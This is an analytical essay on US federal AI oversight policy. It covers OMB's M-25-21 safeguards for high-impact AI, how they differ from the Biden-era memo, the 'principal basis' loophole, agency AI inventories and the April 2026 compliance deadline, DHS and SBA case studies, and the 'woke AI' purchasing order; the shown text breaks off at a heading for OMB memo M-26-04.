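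### The seven minimum practices

| Practice | What the agency must do | Example for the fraud model |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before use | Test for the results expected in the real world and plan how to reduce risks. An agency without access to the code, model or data must query the system or have the vendor run test data | Score recent claims that investigators have already checked |
| Impact assessment | Document the purpose and benefits, the data, possible effects on privacy and civil rights, a schedule for reassessment, costs, an independent reviewer's findings, and the signature of the official who accepts the risk | The head of payments signs for the risk of wrongful freezes |
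| Monitoring | Test and review the system periodically, where feasible, for problems that include possible violations of civil rights law, and correct them | Notice that flags have doubled since the claim form changed |
| Training | Teach operators to interpret the output and act on it | Investigators learn that only three flags in ten are right |
| Human oversight | Provide suitable oversight and accountability and, when practicable, a fail-safe | A manager can halt all freezes |
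| Appeals | Give affected people timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate | A claimant asks a person to lift a freeze |
| Feedback | Let users and the public comment, where appropriate, and use what they say | A tenants' group reports evictions |

If a high-impact system does not comply, the agency must safely stop using it. Agencies had until April 2026 to document their compliance.

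An agency could complete all seven practices that OMB memo M-25-21 requires for high-impact AI without counting a fraud-detection model's errors by demographic group. The impact assessment must describe any information in the data about legally protected classes, and any plans to reduce expected harms "such as unlawful discrimination". A careful assessor would want the error counts for each group before signing, but the memo does not require them. The independent reviewer must not have helped develop the system, but works for the same agency. The reviewer can raise concerns but cannot block the system.

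### Pilots, waivers and exemptions

Pilot programs are exempt from the minimum practices if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer has certified them. The agency must still apply the practices "where practicable" and, when possible, let people choose whether to take part. Vought sets no maximum size or length, so an agency might describe a year-long trial of the fraud model in one state as a pilot, even if it froze thousands of payments.

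The chief AI officer can also waive an individual practice for a particular system if a written risk assessment finds that following the practice would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The first ground could justify waiving part of the feedback process for a fraud model if a detailed public consultation would teach criminals how to avoid being flagged. The second is more open to abuse, because an agency that depends on a system can nearly always argue that interrupting it would be disruptive. The officer may not delegate the decision, and must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days, certify every year that it is still valid and publish a summary.

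Intelligence agencies are exempt from the minimum practices, although Vought encourages them to comply. The exemption also applies within other departments. In *A Start for AI Transparency at DHS with Room to Grow*, Just Security points out that it covers Homeland Security's Office of Intelligence and Analysis, which has a domestic focus and a history of targeting Americans' political expression.

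The memo does not apply to AI that is part of a national security system, a legal category that includes systems for intelligence, military command and weapons. For these, Vought refers agencies to other policies, including the Defense Department's 2022 responsible AI pathway and the intelligence community's ethical principles. Neither is a strong substitute, given Hegseth's 2026 strategy and how little force the intelligence principles have.

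The Defense Department is not wholly exempt from the minimum practices. If it used AI to screen applicants for ordinary civilian jobs, outside any national security system, it would have to follow them. But the department does not have to publish an inventory of its individual AI uses, so outsiders would find it hard to check whether it did.

### What changed from M-24-10

M-24-10, Shalanda Young's memo under Biden, defined two categories of AI. "Rights-impacting" AI affected matters such as civil liberties, equal opportunity and access to services, while "safety-impacting" AI could endanger people, the environment, infrastructure or strategic assets. Agencies had to follow a common set of practices for both, and several more for rights-impacting AI.

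| Subject | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Basic test | Output is a principal basis for a decision; for safety, also output that "produces an action" | Output is a principal basis for a decision or action |
| Presumption | Covers AI that would "control or significantly influence" listed activities | Covers AI that is a principal basis for listed decisions |
| Rebuttal | Only by the chief AI officer, after a risk assessment, with a report to OMB within 30 days | By an appropriate official, in writing; OMB sees it on request |
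| Testing | Required; the agency should not use AI that fails to show its benefits | Required |
| Impact assessment | Required; benefits must meaningfully outweigh risks | Required, with costs and a signature accepting the risk, but no such balancing test |
| Independent review | Required | Required |
| Monitoring | Required, with human review at least once a year | Required where feasible, with periodic human review |
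| Training and oversight | Required | Required |
| Disparities between groups | The agency must look for them and reduce harmful ones | No separate duty |
| Notice that AI is in use | Required for people likely to be affected | Dropped, apart from the inventory and some pilots |
| Notice of an adverse decision | Required for rights-impacting AI | Dropped |
| Appeal to a person | Rights-impacting AI, where practicable | All high-impact AI, when appropriate |
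| Opting out | Required for rights-impacting AI where practicable, with exceptions | Dropped, except in pilots where possible |
| Public involvement | Consultation with affected communities | An option to submit feedback |
| Extra time | OMB could grant one extension of up to a year | No extensions, but pilots are exempt |
| Waivers | By the chief AI officer | By the chief AI officer, on the same grounds |
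| Intelligence agencies and national security systems | Exempt | Exempt |

The largest loss is in protections against disparities. Young required agencies to test rights-impacting AI in realistic conditions for significant differences in performance across demographic groups. They also had to reduce disparities that led to unlawful discrimination or harmful bias, or that made government less equitable. If an agency could not adequately reduce the risk of unlawful discrimination, it had to stop using the AI for decisions, as far as the law allowed. Young also advised agencies to check whether a model could use other information as a stand-in for a protected trait.

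Under these rules, the benefits agency would have had to look for the gap in false positives between groups A and B, and would have had trouble defending it. Under M-25-21, the agency only has to plan for expected harms such as "unlawful discrimination". That is a much weaker requirement for an unintended gap in a federal benefits program, and disparate impact law may not cover such a gap at all.

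A small change in how the two directors list AI risks fits the same pattern. Young included outputs that "are discriminatory or have a discriminatory effect", while Vought included outputs that "discriminate on the basis of a protected characteristic" but did not mention discriminatory effects. Vought signed his memo 20 days before Trump ordered agencies to move away from disparate impact.

The right of appeal survived, but the loss of notice also weakens it. Young's memo, M-24-10, required agencies to tell people when AI led to an adverse decision about them, and gave "deeming a transaction fraudulent" as an example. A claimant whose payment stops may now be able to appeal without learning that software was involved. Removing the opt-out requirement makes no difference in this case, because M-24-10 never required an opt-out for AI used solely to detect fraud.

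The list of uses presumed to be high-impact is also shorter. It no longer includes deciding who faces a financial audit, underwriting mortgages, screening tenants, detecting emotions or making recommendations about child custody, all of which Young had listed. Any of these can still meet the general definition. But the IRS, for example, could now argue that its audit selection model is not on the list, so it does not have to explain in writing why it left out the minimum practices. The category for fraud against government services might cover some audits of refundable credits, but not audits in general.

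M-25-21 is stricter in a few respects. People affected by AI that endangers only their safety now have a right to appeal when appropriate, and a named official must accept the risk. Cody Venzke of the ACLU welcomed the emphasis on AI that works for the public, and the ACLU noted that testing, impact assessments, monitoring and appeals remained. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology found more overlap than he had expected, according to IAPP's *OMB memos outline government's new AI use, procurement standards*. He thought a single category would be easier for agencies, which now make only one determination.

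Agencies already had discretion under the Biden administration's M-24-10, which also relied on the phrase "a principal basis." Amos Toh of the Brennan Center told Federal News Network that the memo was robust but had "major loopholes" that agencies could use to avoid its safeguards.

### What counts as a principal basis

Just Security argues that the AI's output need only be an important factor in a decision, not the predominant one, because "a principal basis," unlike "the principal basis," can be one of several.

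Vought writes that AI can be high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight", so an agency cannot escape the rules merely by having someone approve each output. But he adds in a footnote that AI can be part of a decision process in a high-impact category without being a principal basis for the decision. The two statements are compatible because the classification depends on how much the decision relies on the AI's output. The memo gives no method for measuring that reliance, so an official who wants to avoid the minimum practices can cite the footnote.

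Vought also acknowledges that AI can create risks when it "merely informs" a decision or when it "silently declines to take an action". He does not require the minimum practices in those cases unless the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision or action.

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a federal job. Software ranks their résumés, and a personnel officer reads the top 50 applications and chooses ten people to interview. The officer has good independent reasons for choosing those ten, but nobody read the other 950 applications, so the ranking was the only basis for rejecting them. This use is clearly high-impact, and checking the top 50 more carefully would not change that. The classification would be less clear if the officer read all 1,000 applications before seeing the ranking.

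Agencies have been inconsistent in classifying AI tools that score applicants. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) used GPT-4 to score job applicants and listed the tool as high-impact, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). The Department of Health and Human Services planned to have AI "do the first cut at scoring" essays for nursing scholarships. In 2024, it placed the tool in a category that required extra safeguards, but its 2025 inventory did not even list the tool as presumed high-impact, according to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact'*.

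An immigration officer photographs someone in the street, and an app matches the face to a person with a deportation order. The officer compares the two photos, agrees with the match and makes an arrest. The match is still a principal basis for the arrest, because the officer only re-examined the same evidence, and mistakes are hard to spot when the software has already picked out a similar face. This argument would be weaker if the officer made the arrest only after finding an identity document that independently gave the same name.

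Homeland Security's last known policy forbids using face recognition as the "sole basis" for enforcement, according to the *Coalition Letter on ICE Mobile Fortify* (2025) from the Electronic Privacy Information Center and other groups. Complying with that policy would not make Mobile Fortify, ICE's face recognition app, low-impact, because a match can be a principal basis for enforcement without being the only one. The groups allege that ICE goes further and treats a match as conclusive proof of immigration status. The department listed the app as high-impact. It decided that a visa database immigration officers search with face recognition to detect fraud was not high-impact and called it an advanced search function, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026).

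If a fraud score of 70 automatically freezes a payment, the score is a principal basis for the decision. If a caseworker instead reads each flagged file and decides whether to freeze the payment, an agency could say that the evidence in the file is now the basis. Whether this is true depends on how often caseworkers follow the flag. The score still determines most outcomes if they freeze nearly every flagged payment. If they often find that the file does not support the flag, the score may only be a reason to open the file.

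The inequality can remain even when caseworkers genuinely review the model's flags. Suppose they clear a fifth of the honest claims flagged in each group. Wrongful freezes fall from 95 to 76 in group A and from 180 to 144 in group B. The false positive rates fall to 8% and 16%, so honest claimants in group B are still twice as likely to lose their payments temporarily. M-25-21 would not require an agency to find this disparity if the agency had classified the model as low-impact because of the caseworkers' review.

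### OPM's memo on hiring

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, issued a memo on high-impact AI in hiring on 27 August 2026. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* advises agencies that most common uses of AI in hiring, including most of those for evaluating applicants, are generally not high-impact if agencies meet certain conditions. In *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*, OPM's chief information officer, Adam Starr, explained that OPM wrote the memo because agencies were being "overly cautious". He argued that a personnel officer who tries AI takes the blame if it goes wrong, while others get the benefit of faster hiring. Filling a federal job took 87 days on average, against a target of 80.

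OPM's test, which it calls "functional, not formal," asks what actually justifies a decision. If an official independently reviews the evidence, evaluates the reasoning and adopts the result, the official's judgment justifies the decision, and the AI's output is generally not a principal basis for it. Starr gives the example of checking whether an applicant meets a job's minimum qualifications. The job requirements and the résumé determine the answer, and AI that highlights the relevant lines only helps the official find it.

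The conditions are stricter than the headline suggests:

| Use of AI | Generally not high-impact if | High-impact if |
|---|---|---|
| Screening résumés for minimum qualifications | The official reviews the whole application and would reach the same result from the original documents | Officials in practice approve the output without reviewing the record |
| Recommending that an applicant be rejected or selected | The official's reasons rest on specific evidence in the application | The official merely restates the AI's reasons |
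| Scoring or ranking applicants | Each score can be traced to the agency's scoring plan and the applicant's answers, and an official checks and certifies it | Nobody can trace or review how the AI produced the score |

Other federal hiring rules apply regardless of the classification. Agencies must show that their selection methods relate to the job, apply veterans' preference correctly and accommodate disabled applicants. OPM consulted OMB on its assessments but states that they are not official OMB determinations and that M-25-21 prevails where they conflict with it. Each agency must still document its own decision, and OPM supplies a template for this.

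Anex-Ries thought the clearer instructions were generally a positive step. But he told FedScoop, in *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026), that a tool "can have a really significant impact on an outcome" and still not be subject to the safeguards. He called the advice on evaluating applicants the most striking example, since a summary or recommendation will probably influence whom an agency hires. OPM points out that high-impact status would not ban such a tool.

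His objection identifies a real gap in OPM's reasoning, because the reasons that justify a decision may not be what caused it. Suppose the ranker puts a qualified applicant 400th. An official reads her file, finds it less impressive than those of the top-ranked applicants, and records accurate reasons for rejecting her. Those reasons justify the decision, but the official might have read the same file more generously if the ranker had put her third. This is a serious possibility, because people in experiments have followed biased hiring advice.

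OPM partly guards against this by requiring that the official would reach the same result from the source documents. Meeting that condition properly means studying every application, which would use up much of the time the AI was meant to save. If officials take shortcuts, the use becomes high-impact under OPM's own test. OPM leaves some room for a shortcut in scoring by letting officials review how the AI reached a score "in summary form", but an official who reads only that summary is still relying heavily on the software.

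A week after the memo, CBS News' *AI interviews rolling out for some federal government hires, sources say* (2026) reported that the government was about to test AI interviews on applicants to its Tech Force, a program that recruits technology experts for two-year terms.

### Whether AI is part of the decision at all

A simpler rule would require safeguards whenever AI is part of a decision that affects people's rights or safety, even if its output carries little weight. Just Security comes close to proposing this for immigration. The Department of Homeland Security first presumed that all its immigration AI was rights-impacting, then withdrew many of those designations by strictly applying the "principal basis" test. One was for a border system that distinguishes people from animals and vehicles. The department reasoned that an agent reviews each detection before acting, but the system exists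 to start a chain of events that can end with someone being detained. On this view, the risk comes from the whole operation, not just the software's output.

The résumé ranker, the face match and the fraud score would all clearly need safeguards under such a rule, and officials could not avoid them by citing a human reviewer. But the rule would also cover minor tools, such as software that straightens scanned pages in a benefits file. Agencies might produce hundreds of perfunctory assessments and give the dangerous systems less attention. They could limit the burden by keeping assessments of minor tools very short, since M-25-21 already calls for risk management in proportion to the expected risk.

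M-24-10's phrase "control or significantly influence" is a compromise, although Young used it only for the presumption and kept "a principal basis" as the final test. An agency can also measure influence. The benefits agency could show the fraud scores to one group of caseworkers but not to another group reading the same files. If the first group froze 20% of the payments and the second froze 8%, the agency would know that the score was changing decisions, whatever reasons the caseworkers recorded.

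## What agencies did when the rules took effect

M-25-21 does not require agencies to run such an experiment. Outsiders have to judge compliance mostly from the AI inventories, in which agencies describe their own systems. An entry for the fraud model would give its purpose, its stage of development and whether the agency considers it high-impact. For high-impact systems, further fields cover the minimum practices. The benefits agency could truthfully fill in every field without revealing the gap in false positives between groups A and B.

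### The inventories up to 2024

President Trump's Executive Order 13960, which created the inventory, exempted classified and sensitive uses. The Advancing American AI Act of December 2022 requires agencies to share their inventories with one another and make them public, as GAO explained in a July 2025 audit. Because a statute now requires the inventory, a president can't end it by revoking the order.

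The early inventories were poor. In December 2023, GAO reported that 20 of the 23 large civilian agencies it reviewed had together listed about 1,200 AI uses for fiscal 2022. Only five of the 20 gave complete information about every use, and two had listed software they later decided was not AI.

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) both over-reported and under-reported its AI uses. In February 2024 GAO looked at the two cybersecurity uses in the department's inventory and found that one was not AI and that the department did not check such entries. A year later the department's inspector general found that DHS had left 66 uses out of its mandatory reporting, including the face recognition system of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026).

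Reporting improved in 2024, when the Biden administration gave agencies more detailed instructions. According to the Justice Department's *AI Inventory* page, all 42 of the department's components answered its request for information. The department listed 241 uses, up from 15 the year before. The thorough search probably explains much of the increase, since the department's actual use of AI is unlikely to have grown sixteenfold in a year. Homeland Security went from 67 uses to 158 active ones over the same period, which Just Security called a significant achievement.

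### The 2025 figures

Agencies reported 3,611 AI uses for 2025 and classified 445 of them (12.3%) as high-impact. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counts 41 reporting agencies, while Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* gives 56. The 3,611 uses exclude those of the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, as well as any AI that the Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's cost-cutting team, brought into other agencies.

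AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a tally of OMB's data by a small independent site, shows how unevenly agencies apply the high-impact label:

| Agency | All uses | High-impact | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | 367 | 215 | 59% |
| Justice | 314 | 114 | 36% |
| Social Security Administration | 33 | 9 | 27% |
| Homeland Security | 238 | 55 | 23% |
| Energy | 340 | 29 | 9% |
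| Treasury | 129 | 4 | 3% |
| Agriculture | 162 | 4 | 2% |
| Health and Human Services | 447 | 2 | 0.4% |
| NASA | 425 | 1 | 0.2% |

Veterans Affairs, Justice and Homeland Security account for 86% of all high-impact uses. Some of the variation among agencies makes sense, since Veterans Affairs treats patients and NASA says its figure is low because most of its AI is still in research. It is harder to believe that the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which has the longest inventory in the government, has only two uses that significantly affect people's health, benefits or rights.

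Agencies also listed 110 uses that M-25-21 presumes to be high-impact but that officials decided were not. Valerie Wirtschafter, who wrote the Brookings report, said in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* that the usual reason was that the AI's output was not a principal basis for a decision. She called that definition "extremely narrow".

Wirtschafter matched more than 1,000 AI uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories and found that most of those with special status under Biden's categories kept it under Trump's. Of the uses that agencies had labeled rights-impacting or safety-impacting in 2024, 175 became high-impact and 32 lost their special status. The 32 included nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department, among them software that helps FBI field offices prioritize threats. Eight other uses, including some in medical diagnosis and billing,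 gained special status for the first time. Because many entries lack a permanent identifier, she could match uses only by agency and name, so her comparison would have missed any tool that was renamed.

### How much federal AI use grew

Government Executive reported that the number of federal AI uses grew 105% for 2025, from 1,757 in 2024. Brookings reported 69% growth, which implies a 2024 figure of about 2,130. The two probably used different versions of the 2024 inventory. The CIO Council's *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference* links to a version dated 16 December 2024, and the Federation of American Scientists put the total at the end of that year at just over 1,700. OMB's *2024 Federal AI Use Case Inventory* page has a version dated 23 January 2025, which is the better baseline because it includes agencies' late entries.

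Even the 69% figure overstates how much more AI agencies use. NASA's count rose from 18 to 425, but a spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency's actual use had not changed much. NASA had begun to list research and development uses that it previously left out. Its earlier count of 18 was also unusually low, since it had been one of the two agencies with the most entries in fiscal 2022. NASA and the Energy Department both told GAO that a clarified definition of research had reduced their 2024 totals. Energy's count then more than quadrupled in 2025.

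| Comparison | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 baseline | 1,757 | 3,611 | 105% |
| January 2025 baseline | about 2,130 | 3,611 | 69% |
| January baseline, without NASA | about 2,110 | 3,186 | 51% |
| January baseline, without NASA or Energy | about 2,030 | 2,846 | 40% |

The last row may understate growth, since some of Energy's new entries are presumably new systems. But it is a better guide to growth than the headline figure, which *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) relies on when it says the list has grown by 70% since Biden left office. NASA's research entries also lower the high-impact share. Without NASA, that share would be 13.9%, compared with about 16.5% for Biden's two categories in 2024.

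A count of entries also does not measure how many people a system affects. More than three quarters of the largest agencies reported giving a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Copilot to at least 10,000 employees, according to OMB's deputy director for management. An entry for one of those chatbots counts the same as an entry for a small pilot. Agencies described 1,040 of the listed uses as deployed and 1,479 as not yet deployed. The rest were pilots, retired systems or entries with no stage given.

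### The April 2026 deadline

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document the minimum practices for their high-impact AI or stop using it. For FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, reporters asked 28 agencies what they had done.

| Agency | Response to the deadline |
|---|---|
| Labor | Reported full compliance for its one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information, and said it had paused or ended any use that fell short |
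| Veterans Affairs | Filled in the compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses, and retired four others or moved them back to development |
| NASA | Said its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but listed its monitoring as unfinished and its independent review as not done |
| State | Retired one high-impact pilot, and gave no information on appeals for its other two high-impact uses |
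| Environmental Protection Agency | Decided that a records system was not high-impact after all, and had not finished the practices for its one deployed high-impact use |
| Energy | Decided that its two deployed high-impact uses, both Microsoft Copilot products, were not high-impact |
| General Services Administration | Said it had not had to end any use, but published an inventory without risk levels |
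| Commerce, HHS, Homeland Security, Justice, Transportation | Posted no update and did not answer FedScoop |

A few agencies had nothing to document because they had identified no high-impact AI. They included the National Science Foundation, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Small Business Administration. The Department of the Interior's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use Case Inventory* also lists none.

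Reclassifying a system just before the deadline can be correct, even if it looks suspicious. An assistant that drafts emails for laboratory staff is unlikely to be a principal basis for a decision about anyone's rights, and the Energy Department may have been too cautious when it first classified the system.

FedScoop found only one waiver in use, also at the Energy Department. The chief AI officer had waived the independent review of a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The department classified that tool as not high-impact, so the tool did not need a waiver.

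The scarcity of waivers is weak evidence of compliance, because agencies have easier ways to avoid a practice. A waiver covers a single practice and must go to OMB, but an official can avoid all seven practices with one written justification for deciding that a system is not high-impact. Moving the system back to a pilot also avoids most of them. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology expects agencies to use waivers more often as they get to know the process.

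OMB's combined data make compliance look worse than the agencies' statements do. By AI Analytics' count, about 71% of the 445 high-impact entries are blank for each safeguard. Only 45 list completed testing, and 16 list an established appeal process. But a blank field does not prove that the agency skipped the work. Many of the 445 systems are not in use yet, so their safeguards are not due. The combined file may also lack information that agencies later posted on their own websites, as Veterans Affairs did for its 90 systems.

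Wirtschafter looked only at deployed high-impact uses, which avoids the problem of systems not yet in use, and found that more than 85% of them lacked at least some of the required information. Her report came out on 15 April, so it too may have missed late updates. The figure for appeals is worrying even if we count only the 128 entries that included any answer about them. Only 16 of those had an appeals process in place, while 78 listed one as in progress and 34 were marked as not applicable.

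### Homeland Security in January 2026

DHS published its 2025 inventory on 28 January 2026, during protests over its immigration raids. It classified 51 of its active uses as high-impact and 108 as not high-impact. Another 46 fell into categories presumed to be high-impact, but officials determined that they were not. DHS thus exempted almost half of the 97 active uses that it had classified or had to presume as high-impact. Across the government, the share was about a fifth.

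Many of the 46 belonged to ICE and to Customs and Border Protection (CBP). One was ELITE, short for Enhanced Lead Identification & Targeting for Enforcement, which ICE bought from the data company Palantir. It uses generative AI to extract addresses from records such as warrants and rap sheets. DHS reasoned that the tool only produces addresses, that addresses are not a principal basis for any decision, and that officers check each lead before they act.

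Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, calls this kind of defense a fallacy. She describes ELITE as an app agents use to map possible deportation targets in an area. If that is how agents use it, the tool affects which streets they go to and whose doors they knock on. An officer's later check can stop a wrongful arrest, but it can't undo a visit to the wrong family's home. DHS's defense is stronger if officers already have a name and use the software only to avoid reading a long file.

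The 51 high-impact uses included Mobile Fortify, ICE's face recognition app. Officers had been using it since May 2025, but the January inventory showed that ICE had not finished its impact assessment or monitoring plans. The app also had no fail-safe and no way for people to appeal. MeriTalk reported that, according to DHS, ICE did not own the app's models and had not trained, tested or evaluated them. CBP runs the matching systems and may have tested them, but ICE officers are the ones who stop people based on a match. M-25-21 requires agencies in such cases to test the app from the outside, which ICE could still have done by photographing volunteers in the street and counting the mistakes.

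GAO reviewed the January inventory in February and found that it contained the required information, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026). However, an entry that lists an impact assessment as "in progress" fills in the required field even though the assessment is unfinished.

### The July revision

DHS missed the April deadline and posted a revised inventory in July. It now had more than 50 high-impact uses at various stages, and it had generally filled in the sections on safeguards. FedScoop compared the two versions and found these changes, among others:

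| System | January | July |
|---|---|---|
| Hurricane Score (ICE) | High-impact, in use since 2019 | Retired |
| Résumé screening (ICE) | High-impact, in use since that month | Retired |
| License Plate Capture and Analysis (ICE) | High-impact, safeguards "in progress" | Back to a pilot, safeguard entries removed |
| Traveler Self-Service Mobile Identity (CBP) | High-impact, safeguard entries filled in | Not high-impact, safeguard entries removed |
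| Real-Time Language Translation Services (ICE) | Not yet deployed | Deployed, with a start date of June 2025 |
| Answer Engine (Transportation Security Administration) | Lower classification | High-impact |

The Hurricane Score rated how likely immigrants were to go into hiding, from 1 (unlikely) to 5 (likely), when ICE was monitoring them in the community instead of detaining them. According to *Five Findings from an Analysis* (Shah, 2025), the department had closed several other AI programs by the end of 2024, including one that analyzed the text of asylum applications, but still kept the Hurricane Score. Wirtschafter guessed that ICE later dropped it because it had not helped as the agency intended. The new safeguards may also have contributed, since ICE would have had to document tests of a model that had been influencing decisions for seven years.

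ICE's change to the license plate tool is harder to defend. The tool had been operational since September 2025, and ICE gave no reason for calling it a pilot ten months later. The exemption covers only limited pilots, so a tool already in regular use probably doesn't qualify. The entries ICE removed had shown only that the work was unfinished, but without them readers can't tell whether it was ever finished.

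CBP's change to the traveler identity tool is worse because the agency had already filled in the safeguard entries, then erased them when it reclassified the tool without explanation. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology said that CBP had "done the work, but then deleted the evidence of it". DHS should have explained the new classification, as it did when it ruled out its visa database. The classification may still be right, since CBP could have concluded on closer study that officers don't rely much on the tool.

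The revision also corrected some errors. ICE had used the translation software in immigration interviews for a year before the public inventory showed it as deployed. Bowman said the agency had hidden this, whether deliberately or not, but he praised the new entry for naming the vendor, the risks and the steps ICE had taken to reduce them. The Coast Guard had a camera system for finding people in the water, which it listed as a pilot even though the system had been operational since September 2024. It has now retired the system.

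By June, Mobile Fortify's entry stated that ICE had established "sufficient monitoring protocols". According to EconoTimes, the entry gave no error rate or monitoring results. Outsiders therefore cannot tell from it how many mistakes ICE has found.

In October, Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center and Eoghan Stafford published a broader critique, *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (2026), which argues that DHS and ICE have not met even the minimal transparency standards that the Trump administration set. This doesn't necessarily contradict GAO, which asked whether the required information was present, while the critics asked whether the public could use it to judge a system's risks. DHS has said little in its defense, and it did not respond when FedScoop asked for comment on the January and July versions.

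### A real fraud model at the Small Business Administration

The Small Business Administration (SBA) backs loans to small firms and issued large sums in emergency loans during the COVID-19 pandemic. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Says SBA Did Not Consistently Report AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that the agency first published an AI inventory in March 2026, more than five years after Trump's order.

That inventory omitted a pilot program to detect fraud in pandemic loans. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) describes the warning that the agency's inspector general published in September 2026 after discovering the omission. The inspector general believed the pilot was high-impact. SBA managers disagreed, although they accepted that the model could flag loans as fraudulent.

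The managers' position is weak. Fraud detection in government services is presumed to be high-impact, so the managers needed a written finding to exclude the pilot. They might have justified one if investigators examined every flagged loan from scratch. They could also have claimed the exemption for pilots if the chief AI officer had certified this one. But the inspector general found that the SBA had no process for identifying high-impact AI and had not convened its AI governance board. The agency accepted all six recommendations, including one to create such a process.

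The case also shows why an agency's report that it has no high-impact AI should be checked. The SBA reported none in the spring, and no one challenged this until an auditor with access to the agency's staff asked about a system missing from the list.

### Reasons for the gaps

Observers have offered four main explanations for the uneven record: an unclear definition, too few qualified staff, government shutdowns and weak consequences.

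The vague definition explains some of the disagreement over which systems are high-impact. Sorelle Friedler, who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, told FedScoop that the phrase "principal basis" could confuse some officials and give others a loophole. But vagueness can't explain why agencies left safeguards unfinished for systems they had already accepted as high-impact, such as Mobile Fortify.

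Federal agencies are short of AI staff. Brookings counted 318 federal job listings that asked for AI skills in 2024, but only 160 for full-time roles from the start of 2025 to the spring of 2026. Many of the government's AI specialists had been hired within the year before the Trump administration cut the workforce, and recent hires were the easiest to dismiss. An agency without specialists may not know how to test a model or question a vendor's results. Yet Veterans Affairs, which had the most high-impact systems to document, had filled in the fields for all its deployed ones by April. A staff shortage also wouldn't explain changes to completed entries, since leaving them alone takes no AI expertise.

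The shutdowns account for part of the delay. A 43-day shutdown in the fall of 2025 led OMB to move the inventory deadline from 2 December to 28 January. By the April deadline, a later partial shutdown had limited DHS's operations for more than 50 days. Darrell West of Brookings did not accept this as an excuse, since agencies had known about the deadline for a year. Anex-Ries points out that agencies had been working on similar requirements since Biden's memo of March 2024. Immigration officers also kept using Mobile Fortify during the shutdown, while the paperwork was late.

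Weak consequences best explain the long delays. The agency that must switch off a noncompliant system usually wants to keep it. The SBA went years without an inventory. DHS published its safeguards more than three months late and kept its main enforcement tools running in the meantime.

The deadline still changed what some agencies did. Veterans Affairs pulled back four systems rather than run them without the required safeguards, and Labor paused or ended systems that fell short. The Transportation Security Administration reclassified the Answer Engine, a screening tool, as high-impact and published information about its safeguards. Bowman took this as proof that "this reclassification process can work". The agency also wrote that the requirement for an appeal process did not apply, although Bowman warned that a mistake could get someone detained or kept off a flight.

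## Ideological neutrality as a purchasing requirement

The safeguards for high-impact AI deal mainly with bias that makes a system serve some groups of people worse than others. In July 2025 President Trump gave agencies a rule about political bias, under which they should not buy language models that produce politically slanted text.

A system can treat groups unequally without having a political slant, or have a slant while treating groups equally. Suppose the benefits agency buys a chatbot to answer questions on its website. If the chatbot gives wrong advice on eligibility to 12% of people who write in Spanish and 4% of those who write in English, it treats groups unequally, even if nobody asks it about politics. If it serves everyone equally well but gives only the case for larger benefits when someone asks whether benefits are too generous, it has a political slant. Comparing error rates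 by language would reveal the unequal treatment but not the slant.

### Executive Order 14319

Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), directs agencies to buy only language models developed in accordance with two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires models to be "truthful in responding to user prompts seeking factual information or analysis", put accuracy and objectivity first, and admit uncertainty when the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, requires them to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not slant their answers toward "ideological dogmas". The order gives one example of such a dogma, diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI).

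He argues that Americans will need reliable answers from AI as they increasingly use it to learn, get information and manage their daily lives, and that a model becomes less accurate when its developers build an ideology or a social agenda into it. He calls DEI one of the most pervasive and destructive of these ideologies. His definition of DEI in AI covers suppressing or distorting facts about race or sex, manipulating how races and sexes appear in a model's output, using concepts such as critical race theory, unconscious bias and systemic racism, and discriminating by race or sex. He argues that DEI replaces a commitment to truth with a preference for certain outcomes.

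Trump gives three examples without naming the products. One model changed the race or sex of popes, Founding Fathers and Vikings in images, because its developers had trained it to put DEI ahead of accuracy. Another refused to make images celebrating white people's achievements but made them for people of other races. A third responded that a user should not "misgender" someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. The first is a factual error, and the second is unequal treatment by race, which civil rights lawyers would also call bias. The third is a moral judgment that most people would reject rather than a factual error.

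He also limits the order to purchasing. He writes that the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market but has an obligation not to buy ones that sacrifice accuracy to ideology. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025), however, reports that when he signed it, he said Americans "do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models" and encouraged all American companies to reject it too.

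The neutrality principle bars developers from intentionally encoding partisan or ideological judgments in a model's output unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. Trump also told OMB to let vendors meet this requirement by disclosing documents such as the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model before the user types anything. The ban is therefore partly a disclosure rule. A vendor that instructed its model to favor free-market solutions might comply by publishing that instruction, even though the model would hardly be neutral.

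### OMB memo M-26-04

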